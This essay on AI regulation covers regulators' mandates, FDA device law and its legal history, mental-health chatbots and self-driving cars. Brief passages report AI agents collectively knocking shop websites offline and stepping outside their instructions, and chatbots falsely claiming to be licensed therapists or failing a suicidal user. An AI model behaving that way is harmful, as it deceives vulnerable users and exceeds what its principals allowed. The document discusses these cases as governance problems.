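# How agency mandates and jurisdictional boundaries decide which AI risks get regulated

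## What a regulator's mandate is, and who regulates AI now

A regulator is a public body with legal power over the conduct of others, usually companies. Its mandate, set by a legislature or government, defines its purposes, what it covers and the powers it may use. Most regulators that deal with artificial intelligence today are older than the technology. Lawmakers set them up to oversee medicines, cars, banks or broadcasting, and AI falls under their authority when it is used in one of those fields. As a result, some AI harms have no obvious regulator.

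If a program that reads chest X-rays misses tumours, the responsible regulator in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The maker has to report injuries, run a quality system and usually get the FDA's authorisation before the first sale, and the FDA can order a recall if a fault is dangerous enough. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA regulates newer kinds of AI in the same way. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the clearance of a program derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The program took the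 ordinary route for moderate-risk devices, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Suppose thousands of them, each set up by a different user, meet on a shared platform, learn from one another a trick for getting quicker answers from online shops, and together take the shops' websites offline for a day. No single agent did anything very unusual. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes harms like this, which emerge from many individually reasonable actions and leave no decisive contributor to pursue. The legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about platforms where agents interact: it may be impossible to trace the damage to any one person's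 choices.

It is hard to say which American regulator is responsible for that outage. The FDA has no role unless an agent is a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would need to trace the outage to a particular business's practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists the initiative's subjects as interoperability, security and testing, which are close to the problem, but NIST cannot investigate or punish a company. The shops could try to sue, though *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially for the companies that develop the underlying models. An orphaned risk is a recognised harm that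 no body has both the authority and the duty to address.

### The parts of a mandate

In the United States, Congress writes an agency's mandate into an enabling statute, the law that creates the agency or gives it its powers. The statute sets the agency's purposes, which exclude many issues from its mandate. For medical devices, the FDA looks at safety and effectiveness. If an X-ray program works perfectly but puts half the radiologists in a city out of work, the job losses fall outside that mandate.

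The statute also fixes the agency's jurisdiction, the set of products, firms, people or conduct over which it may lawfully act. Jurisdiction usually depends on a triggering definition, a legal category that something must fit before the agency can regulate it. The FDA's authority over software depends on the definition of "device". In 2016 Congress removed some software from that category, including programs that help clinicians decide on treatment, provided that they meet all four conditions that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. The program must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals. It must work from medical information about a patient or from material such as clinical guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional check the basis for them instead of relying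 primarily on the software. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is still a device. A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's notes and shows its reasons may well meet all four, in which case the FDA does not regulate it as a device.

*Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) sorts an agency's powers into rulemaking, adjudication (applying the rules to particular cases), investigation and enforcement. NIST has none of these powers. It publishes standards, which companies often adopt but don't have to.

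An agency's budget and host department (the larger ministry or agency it sits inside) determine how much the rest of its mandate gets used. The European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts the office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 for similar roles at the UK's AI Security Institute. A host department typically has a say in an agency's money and leadership. The FDA sits in a health department and NIST in the Department of Commerce, so they would probably see the same AI problem differently.

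Saying that an agency "can regulate" something may mean that it is allowed to act, required to act or equipped to act. The FDA may regulate any software that meets the definition of a medical device, and it must review a high-risk device before the device goes on sale, but whether it is equipped to regulate AI devices is disputed. The device rules assume that a product will stay much the same after review, and AI products change. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in advance, and in 2022 Congress wrote such plans into law. In 2024 Congress's audit office, the GAO, still recommended that the agency identify what further changes to its statutory powers it needed, and Congress has since ordered it to assess its authority to monitor AI devices in use. Other stakeholders think the present powers are flexible enough, according to the Congressional Research Service.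 Generative AI adds to the difficulty. The agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI devices by June 2026, and in August FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate and monitor them.

The FTC may bring a case against a firm that makes false claims about an AI product, but no statute requires it to. Sharma and Rozenshtein also worry that the agency could not hire enough technologists to judge the products.

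### Four ways to orphan a risk

Risks lose their owners in four main ways, which later sections take in turn.

Sometimes no legal definition covers an AI risk. The duties in the EU AI Act attach to an AI system and its provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a company links systems from several suppliers through tools it chooses, the resulting chain has no provider under the Act, and nobody has to assess the combination. The company could arguably count as the provider of a new system, which might solve some cases but does little for agents with different owners that interact online. The same work describes MedScan AI, a medical tool in a health centre in the Indian state of Karnataka that can order a confirmatory test without a human. The tool complies with India's device rules and would comply with Europe's, but neither set of rules governs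 the step at which the software acts on its own. *Mind The Gap* (2026), which compares official definitions of agentic AI across four continents, argues more broadly that loose definitions will create safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether an agent does harm. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, identifies a more basic problem, that laws deal with individuals or organisations and a swarm of agents is neither.

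Responsibility for a single risk can also be split between regulators. The US Federal Communications Commission may have authority over AI in telecommunications but not over the same model in a hospital or a bank. For self-driving cars in the US, federal officials regulate the vehicles and the states license drivers. For AI agents in Europe, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the systems that other firms build on them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent's failure may come from the interaction of its model, its tools and its settings, so the facts an investigator needs can be spread across several companies.

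Several agencies could take on some risks, but each waits for another to act. The evidence for this is mixed. In June 2023, Axios found no clear leader on AI in Washington. One industry source described agencies fighting for resources and unwilling to let a rival take charge of AI, while another saw some central leadership from the White House. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center compared the situation to the early internet, over which more than 18 agencies ended up with some authority. An executive at the software company Workday said he had seen little of a turf war. A plausible guess is that agencies compete for the parts of a new subject that bring staff and standing, and avoid the parts that bring only burdens and blame.

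Finally, one agency may have authority over a risk but make it the lowest priority. A consumer agency with a fixed budget and a queue of fraud complaints can legally put off acting on a slow or diffuse AI harm for years.

The remedy depends on why a harm goes unregulated. A new legal definition helps if the statute doesn't cover the harm, but not if an agency already has authority over it and lacks a duty to act or the staff to do so.

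### Who holds authority in late 2026

None of the four largest rule-making powers in AI has put all of AI under one regulator. The United States has no general federal AI law, so agencies' authority over AI comes from older statutes. The United Kingdom divides responsibility for AI among its existing regulators. The EU has a horizontal law, one that applies to a technology in every field, but divides its enforcement. China, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, has legislated for each generation of AI as it arrived. The main bodies are listed below, where "frontier model" means a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability.

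| Place | Body | What it covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | FDA | Software that counts as a medical device | Reviews most AI devices before sale; orders recalls |
| US | FTC | Unfair or deceptive business practices; competition | Investigates and sues |
| US | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Motor vehicles, including automated driving | Sets standards; orders recalls |
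| US | Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities markets, including claims to investors about AI | Makes rules; seeks penalties |
| US | Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of advanced chips and other controlled technology | Grants or refuses licences |
| US | CAISSI, the AI testing centre within NIST | Tests of advanced models | Cannot give companies orders |
| US (state) | California attorney general | Safety disclosures by large frontier developers | Sues for civil penalties |
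| UK | Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data, including its use in AI | Issues orders and fines |
| UK | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Medical devices, including AI software | Restricts or recalls products |
| UK | Financial Conduct Authority | Financial firms, including their use of AI | Makes rules; fines firms |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Tests of advanced models | Cannot give companies orders |
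| EU | AI Office | General-purpose models, and systems a company builds on its own model | Demands information; restricts models; fines |
| EU | National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems | Inspect, recall and fine; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Public generative AI services; recommendation algorithms | Requires filings; penalises |
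| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | AI industry policy and technical standards | Issues standards; licenses telecoms firms |
| China | National Medical Products Administration | Medical devices, including AI software | Approves or registers products |

All four places have a body responsible for the X-ray program, but no body in the table is specifically responsible for how AI agents interact. Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reported that agents are getting better at working together and are stepping outside their instructions more often. China may be the first to give a body this responsibility, since a national framework named agents in 2025 and binding rules have tended to follow such frameworks. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*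 calls the first national one, but it is voluntary for companies.

### Whether mandates decide anything

An agency's mandate may be more a record of political choices than a cause of what gets regulated. Legislators write mandates and can rewrite them, so a gap that lasts for years may be one that nobody with power wanted to close. On this explanation, the X-ray program has a regulator because the public has long demanded safe medicine and the industry has learned to live with oversight. AI agents have none because their makers resist rules, governments want economic growth, and few officials understand the technology. Rewriting the mandate without changing any of those conditions would then achieve little.

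The FDA's recent conduct gives this view some support. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's latest guidance on wellness products and decision-support software as somewhat deregulatory, and the agency made this shift by reinterpreting the exclusions, without any change to the statute. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe the general mechanism, in which political appointees lead many agencies, priorities shift with each administration, and lobbyists press Congress to limit what agencies may do.

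The X-ray program is a difficult example for both sides. It counts as a medical device under a core definition that has barely changed since 1976, when no member of Congress can have had a view on AI in radiology. But when Congress revisited the definition in 2016, it excluded several kinds of software and kept image analysis in, which looks like a choice.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents, a set that leaves out most general laws, and found that nine mentioned multi-agent risks. It suggests that risks matching established regulatory categories, such as privacy and system security, get more references and more operational detail. Mandates would produce that pattern, but so would officials writing about what they already understand, and the paper mentions limited technical expertise as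 a possible reason for thin coverage. The document counts therefore don't settle whether mandates are the cause. The paper's figures also give the claim about detail weak support, since only 22% of the documents that mention system security set out governance measures in any depth, against 45% of the much smaller number that mention toxic content.

Better evidence would come from cases in which a mandate changed but the risk did not, such as when a court rules that a product falls outside an agency's statute or a government moves an office to another department to save money. If oversight then stops, the mandate was part of the reason the risk was regulated. If oversight continues through another law or a voluntary agreement, the political explanation looks stronger.

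The reason a mandate changed matters as much as the change itself. When a disaster leads legislators to widen a mandate, the new law arrives with new concern and often new money, so the case is weak evidence of the mandate's own effect. Court rulings are better evidence because judges are supposed to decide what a statute covers, not how much a danger matters, though Sharma and Rozenshtein connect the courts' recent narrowing of agency power to judges who distrust the administrative state. Cases where concern about a risk rises but the statute stays the same are also informative. In these, the agency either stays out or finds an older law it can use.

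## Legal definitions: which harms a drug regulator can reach

An agency can act on a harm only after its lawyers have described it in the terms of a statute. Several harms in the FDA's history did not fit any term in its statute, and Congress later added terms for some of them.

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its maker, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee, had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and had checked the mixture for flavour but not for safety. No federal law required a safety test. According to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024), the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited misbranded and adulterated products, so officials needed to show that the product was one or the other. They relied on its label, which was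 false because an elixir by definition contained alcohol and this one had none.

To remove the poison from sale, the FDA therefore had to show that the liquid was a drug, which nobody disputed, and that the company had violated the Act. The Act prohibited misnaming a drug but not selling an untested poison, so the penalty was the one Congress had set for a false label. Massengill pleaded guilty to 174 counts, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, and EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the fine at $26,000, the legal maximum, or about $150 a count. If the company had sold the same liquid as a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. Officials wanted to act and assigned most of the agency's field staff to recovering the bottles, but their authority to seize them depended on the word "elixir".

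The 1906 Act had already failed in a similar way. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on misbranding covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not false claims that it cured cancer. Congress banned false claims of that kind a year later, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that by 1937 lawmakers had settled most of their arguments about replacing the 1906 Act, but the bill had stalled until the deaths revived it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is still the FDA's main statute. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it and extended the agency's authority to cosmetics and medical devices, although the FDA began reviewing devices before sale only in 1976.

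The next large change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments ended automatic approval and made companies prove, with well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. Proof of effectiveness would have done little to stop thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and worthless medicines since 1959, and the disaster gave his stalled bill the support it needed. Both laws suggest that a disaster affects when Congress acts more than what it enacts. People who propose an FDA for AI usually mean this system of approval before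 sale.

### Tobacco

The 1938 Act defines drugs and devices partly by their effect on the body. In August 1996 the FDA, under its commissioner David Kessler, used that part of the definition to claim authority over tobacco. It argued that nicotine was a drug, that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and that manufacturers intended the effect because they knew about addiction and designed cigarettes to sustain it. The resulting rules were fairly modest, and mostly restricted sales to minors and advertising that appealed to them.

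The tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion relied first on how the Act works as a whole. The Act requires a device to be reasonably safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, mostly about warnings and advertising, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. During those years the FDA repeatedly told Congress that it had no authority over tobacco. O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance so cryptically. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, answered that nicotine plainly fitted the words of the definition,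 that the Act's purpose was to protect public health, and that the agency could choose remedies short of a ban.

The ruling is close to the test that the previous section proposed, because a court changed the agency's jurisdiction while cigarettes stayed as dangerous as before. The FDA stopped checking whether shops sold to minors, but other controls on youth smoking continued. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies had agreed with 46 states to stop aiming advertisements at young people, and a separate federal law pressed states to enforce their own age limits. Smoking among high-school students fell from 36% in 1997 to just under 20% in 2009, according to a national survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Higher prices probably explain part of the fall. Regulators could still address the harm, but none of them could control the product itself, including its ingredients,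 its nicotine and the introduction of new versions.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The law created a separate category, "tobacco product", so the agency no longer had to decide whether a cigarette could be safe. Officials instead decide whether a measure is appropriate for protecting public health, and they may not ban cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the bill, which fits the political explanation that a mandate changes once the powerful parties accept the change.

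The new category covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so some vaping companies switched to nicotine made in a laboratory and argued that the FDA had no authority over it. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a product or company so that it falls under a weaker regulator or none. In March 2022 Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source.

### Compounded drugs and laboratory tests

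Pharmacists sometimes mix a drug to order, such as for a patient who is allergic to an ingredient in the standard version. American law treats this practice, called compounding, as part of pharmacy, which state boards license, while the FDA oversees drug manufacturers. By 2012 the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts was shipping thousands of vials of an injectable steroid across the country, which looked much more like manufacturing. Some of the vials were contaminated with fungus. The CDC counted 753 infections in 20 states, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors later put the totals at 793 patients and more than 100 deaths.

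The FDA had inspected the company and sent it a warning letter in 2006, and the state board had also investigated it. Part of the difficulty was a 1997 law that exempted compounders from drug approval on certain conditions. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down one condition, a limit on advertising, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the law still applied, so the FDA's powers differed between regions. Margaret Hamburg, the commissioner, told Congress after the outbreak that the agency's authority was unclear and contested. Republicans on the House committee that investigated replied that the FDA had enough authority and had failed to use it. Both could be right, since an agency that doubts its powers has a reason to put off a hard case. In 2017 a jury convicted the company's head, Barry Cadden, of racketeering, mail fraud and selling misbranded drugs, but acquitted him of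 murder.

A 2013 law repaired the exemption and created a new category, the "outsourcing facility", for compounders that meet federal manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections. Registration is voluntary, so a large compounder that doesn't register is still mainly the state's responsibility unless the FDA shows that it has broken the conditions for compounding.

The most recent dispute concerns laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, often to diagnose cancers or rare diseases. The FDA regulates test kits sold to laboratories as devices. It had long claimed the same authority over laboratories' own tests but had mostly chosen not to use it, a practice called enforcement discretion. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out that practice over four years. On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down. Gonzalez, whose law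 firm represented some of the plaintiffs, calls the FDA's discretion "purported" in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (2025), because the plaintiffs believe the agency never had the power it was declining to use.

Jordan held that a laboratory's test is a professional service, whereas the legal definition of a device lists objects, such as instruments, machines and implants. Congress had also passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988, enforced by the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. That law mainly covers whether a laboratory measures accurately. It does not require anyone to check, before a test is used, whether the result tells a doctor something true about the patient's disease.

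In 1969 the Supreme Court had reached the opposite result on a similar question in *United States v. Bacto-Unidisk*. The case concerned paper discs that laboratories used to find which antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. The discs never touched the patient, but the Court let the FDA regulate them as drugs, partly because it thought judges should read a public health statute generously.

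The 2025 ruling is weaker evidence for the effect of mandates than it first appears, because a new administration had taken office between the rule and the judgment, and its officials may no longer have wanted the authority that the court took away. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) predicted that the FDA might well stand down, and Levenson (2025) reports that the health department chose not to appeal.

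### Why courts hold agencies to their statutes

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and a statute can be unclear about what those powers are. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves, rather than defer to an agency because a statute is ambiguous. Judges may still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress may still expressly leave a choice to an agency. Arnold & Porter describes the laboratory-test case as among the first challenges to an FDA rule decided since *Loper Bright*.

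Justice Elena Kagan's dissent used the FDA as an example. The agency regulates proteins as biological products, and someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids is long or complex enough to count as a protein. Kagan argued that Congress would want scientists to decide. She had made the same point about a future AI law at the January 2024 hearing, since Congress could not foresee what the technology would do.

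The major questions doctrine restricts agencies further. An agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and a plausible interpretation of broad words is not enough. The Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-station emissions. In *Brown & Williamson*, one of the doctrine's main precedents, the majority ruled against the FDA even though four justices thought the definition covered nicotine as written. The doctrine can therefore leave an agency with less power than the wording of its statute appears to give it.

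The best argument for this strictness is that elected representatives should make the decisions about a large industry. Another is stability, because companies and patients can't plan around powers that change with each president. The FDA denied authority over tobacco for decades and then claimed it, and its rule on laboratory tests came from one administration and ended under the next. The tobacco case also gives some practical support, since the 2009 law suited cigarettes better than the device rules, which assume that a product can be made safe.

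But Congress took nine years to pass that law, and the agency could do nothing about the product in the meantime. Legislators often choose broad words because they expect new problems. If judges demand clear authorisation for anything important, they in effect require the Congress of 1938 or 1976 to have mentioned products that nobody had invented. When Congress is slow or divided, usually no regulator covers the harm.

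### Intended use and the exclusions for software

The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) quotes the current definition of a device, which covers instruments, machines, implants and other "similar or related" articles, among other things. Unless official drug references recognise the article, it must be intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body other than by chemical action. The definition excludes several kinds of software, under changes Congress made in 2016. Those exclusions would be pointless if no software could be a device, even though Jordan's ruling could be used to argue that software also isn't a physical article.

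Intended use therefore usually decides whether software is a device. Under FDA regulations, officials judge intent from outside evidence, such as labels, advertising, what sales staff tell customers and the circumstances of sale. In *Sottera v. FDA* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could treat electronic cigarettes as drugs or devices only if the seller claimed a therapeutic benefit, such as help with quitting smoking. Without such a claim, they were tobacco products.

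The exclusion for decision-support software covers only programs that advise health professionals, so a chatbot that talks to patients can't qualify. The chatbot may qualify under the wellness exclusion, which Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes as covering software intended solely to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease or condition. Congress let the FDA cancel the decision-support exclusion for a particular kind of software if it finds that serious harm is likely, but gave the agency no such power over wellness software.

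The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. Guidance is not binding, but it shows companies how officials expect to apply the law. Under the 2022 decision-support guidance, a program that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list was a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such programs when only one option is clinically appropriate. The new wellness guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), accepts more wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, provided that the maker sells them for wellness. Six months before the revision, the agency had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about a blood pressure feature.

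The commissioner, Martin Makary, said that the changes would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document mentions AI, and that the FDA published both without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* considers the changes smaller, with some extra flexibility but no wholesale revision.

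The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of software that companies often confuse. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle falls outside the legal definition of a device, so the FDA has no authority to regulate it as one. Software that links a healthy lifestyle to reducing the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules if the software is low-risk. A future commissioner could reverse that choice, but only Congress could change the definition to cover the first kind of software.

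### One chatbot sold in three ways

Suppose a company uses a large language model to build a chatbot that remembers past conversations and replies warmly at any hour. A user tells it that she has stopped eating and wants to die, and it responds with sympathy but never suggests a crisis line or a doctor. The FDA's authority over the chatbot depends on how the company sells it, even though the code and the harm are the same in each case.

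| What the company claims | Legal status | Before sale | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship for lonely people | Probably not a device, since the company makes no claim about disease | No FDA review | No duty to report to the FDA |
| Coaching for everyday stress and better sleep | Excluded as wellness software | No FDA review | No duty to report to the FDA |
| Treatment for major depressive disorder | Device | FDA review, probably with clinical trials | The company must report a death or serious injury; the FDA can order a recall |

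To regulate the companion, the FDA would have to show that the company intended it for treatment or to affect a function of the body. Relieving loneliness arguably affects the brain, but the FDA lost a similar argument over nicotine. The argument would also cover a huge number of ordinary products, and the FDA has long left general-purpose software alone, so a court would probably ask for clearer authorisation from Congress. The FDA could more easily rely on the company's own conduct. If its advertisements feature customers whose depression lifted, officials could use them as evidence of intended use. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's own statements count in the same way. At the advisory meeting described below, the researchers William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

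The company is safest if its wellness coach never mentions a disorder, but the FDA also leaves some room between wellness and treatment. Its policy on software functions lists products for which it does not intend to enforce the device rules, including apps that help people with a diagnosed condition such as depression practise coping skills, for example through a "skill of the day". The policy was written for apps that deliver fixed exercises and fits poorly with a chatbot that improvises its answers.

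Companies selling the treatment version have the most work to do. The FDA's existing rules for digital therapies without AI that patients use alongside ordinary care require software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled trials. A new kind of device usually goes through the De Novo process, which is for low- or moderate-risk products with no equivalent on sale. These requirements give companies a strong reason to claim less for their products. Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Slingshot AI built a foundation model for psychology but sells its app, Ash, as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems. Thomas Hull of Slingshot told the FDA's advisers that such products can stay low-risk under existing guidance.

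A company that says its product treats depression must run trials and report injuries, while a competitor with a similar product and a vaguer claim avoids both requirements. Basing the test on medical claims protects buyers who rely on them, as Congress intended in 1938. It works less well for a product that people use as a therapist regardless of the label.

State licensing law regulates services, so it can reach some of these products. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the seller's description still matters. State and federal consumer-protection officials have also acted on companion chatbots, under laws that a later section covers.

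### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by limiting the discussion to devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions and excluding broadly available generative AI tools. The discussion therefore left out the chatbots that most people were using for support.

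The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy. Members saw benefits in earlier and wider access to treatment, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also wanted trials with better comparison groups than a waiting list, and monitoring after sale because the model would keep changing.

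Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the meeting about Therabot, a chatbot trained on conversations that experts wrote by hand. The best evidence available is a randomised trial in which its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly. The advice about comparison groups matters here because the trial compared users with people on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from regular attention rather than the therapy itself.

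The FDA then varied the claim while keeping the product much the same. It asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription to people with a diagnosis, then letting it diagnose depression itself, and then letting it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. Members thought each expansion carried more risk. They doubted that current systems could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent, and they strongly opposed unsupervised use by children.

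Several speakers criticised the boundary itself. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that wellness and mental health products overlap, and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that people use for purposes other than those companies market them for. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because so many young people with chronic illnesses use them for support. But Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried that if the FDA authorised an autonomous chatbot, the company might use the authorisation to defend itself against people it had harmed.

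### What followed

The FDA has issued no guidance specific to mental health chatbots since the meeting. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

The agency has meanwhile opened a way for such products to reach patients without authorisation. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which opened to applicants in January 2026, the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules requiring approval before sale for devices used in a new Medicare payment scheme. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. Companies must be based in the United States, clinicians must supervise treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects each company to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation.

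By late August four companies had joined, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, is developing a product that uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. This is close to the treatment version of the chatbot above. The advisers had been more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe ones, although they were discussing use without a prescription, and the pilot requires supervision. The legal definition clearly covers Limbic's product, and the FDA has decided not to use some of its powers in exchange for data.

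The FDA's wider effort is its August 2026 discussion paper. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA would rank devices under the proposal by how independently they act and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Developers would test them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour and then in clinical conditions. The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before sale fits existing processes, but the monitoring may need new powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly leaves open whether the agency already has the authority for its proposals.

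*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the October deadline. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two-part ranking and asks the FDA not to call tools "devices" if they fall outside the statutory definition. This would leave the companion and the wellness coach without FDA review.

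## Split authority: self-driving cars between vehicle and driver regulators

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government authority over the design, construction and performance of motor vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, now uses that authority. The states still license drivers, write traffic laws and punish those who break them.

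This division made sense while the car and its driver were separate. An engineer could measure a car's stopping distance, and an examiner could watch a teenager park. Driving software is a part that the manufacturer installs, so it falls under NHTSA. But it also makes decisions that states test human drivers on, such as when to yield and whether to stop at a red light. NHTSA had no standard for driving skill, and state licensing offices had no way to examine a program.

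The mismatch still produces odd results. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 a California law has let officers send the manufacturer a notice instead. Vehicle regulators can also end up enforcing traffic rules. In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software rolled slowly through stop signs. State law sets the duty to stop, but NHTSA treated the breach as a vehicle defect.

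Regulators and companies classify these systems using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and regulators call it an automated driving system.

### Standards written for a human driver

NHTSA regulates vehicles mainly through the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA checks by testing some of them. Cars therefore don't go through a review before sale like the FDA's. NHTSA raised the idea of such a review for automated vehicles in September 2016, but this would require a new law, and Congress has not passed one.

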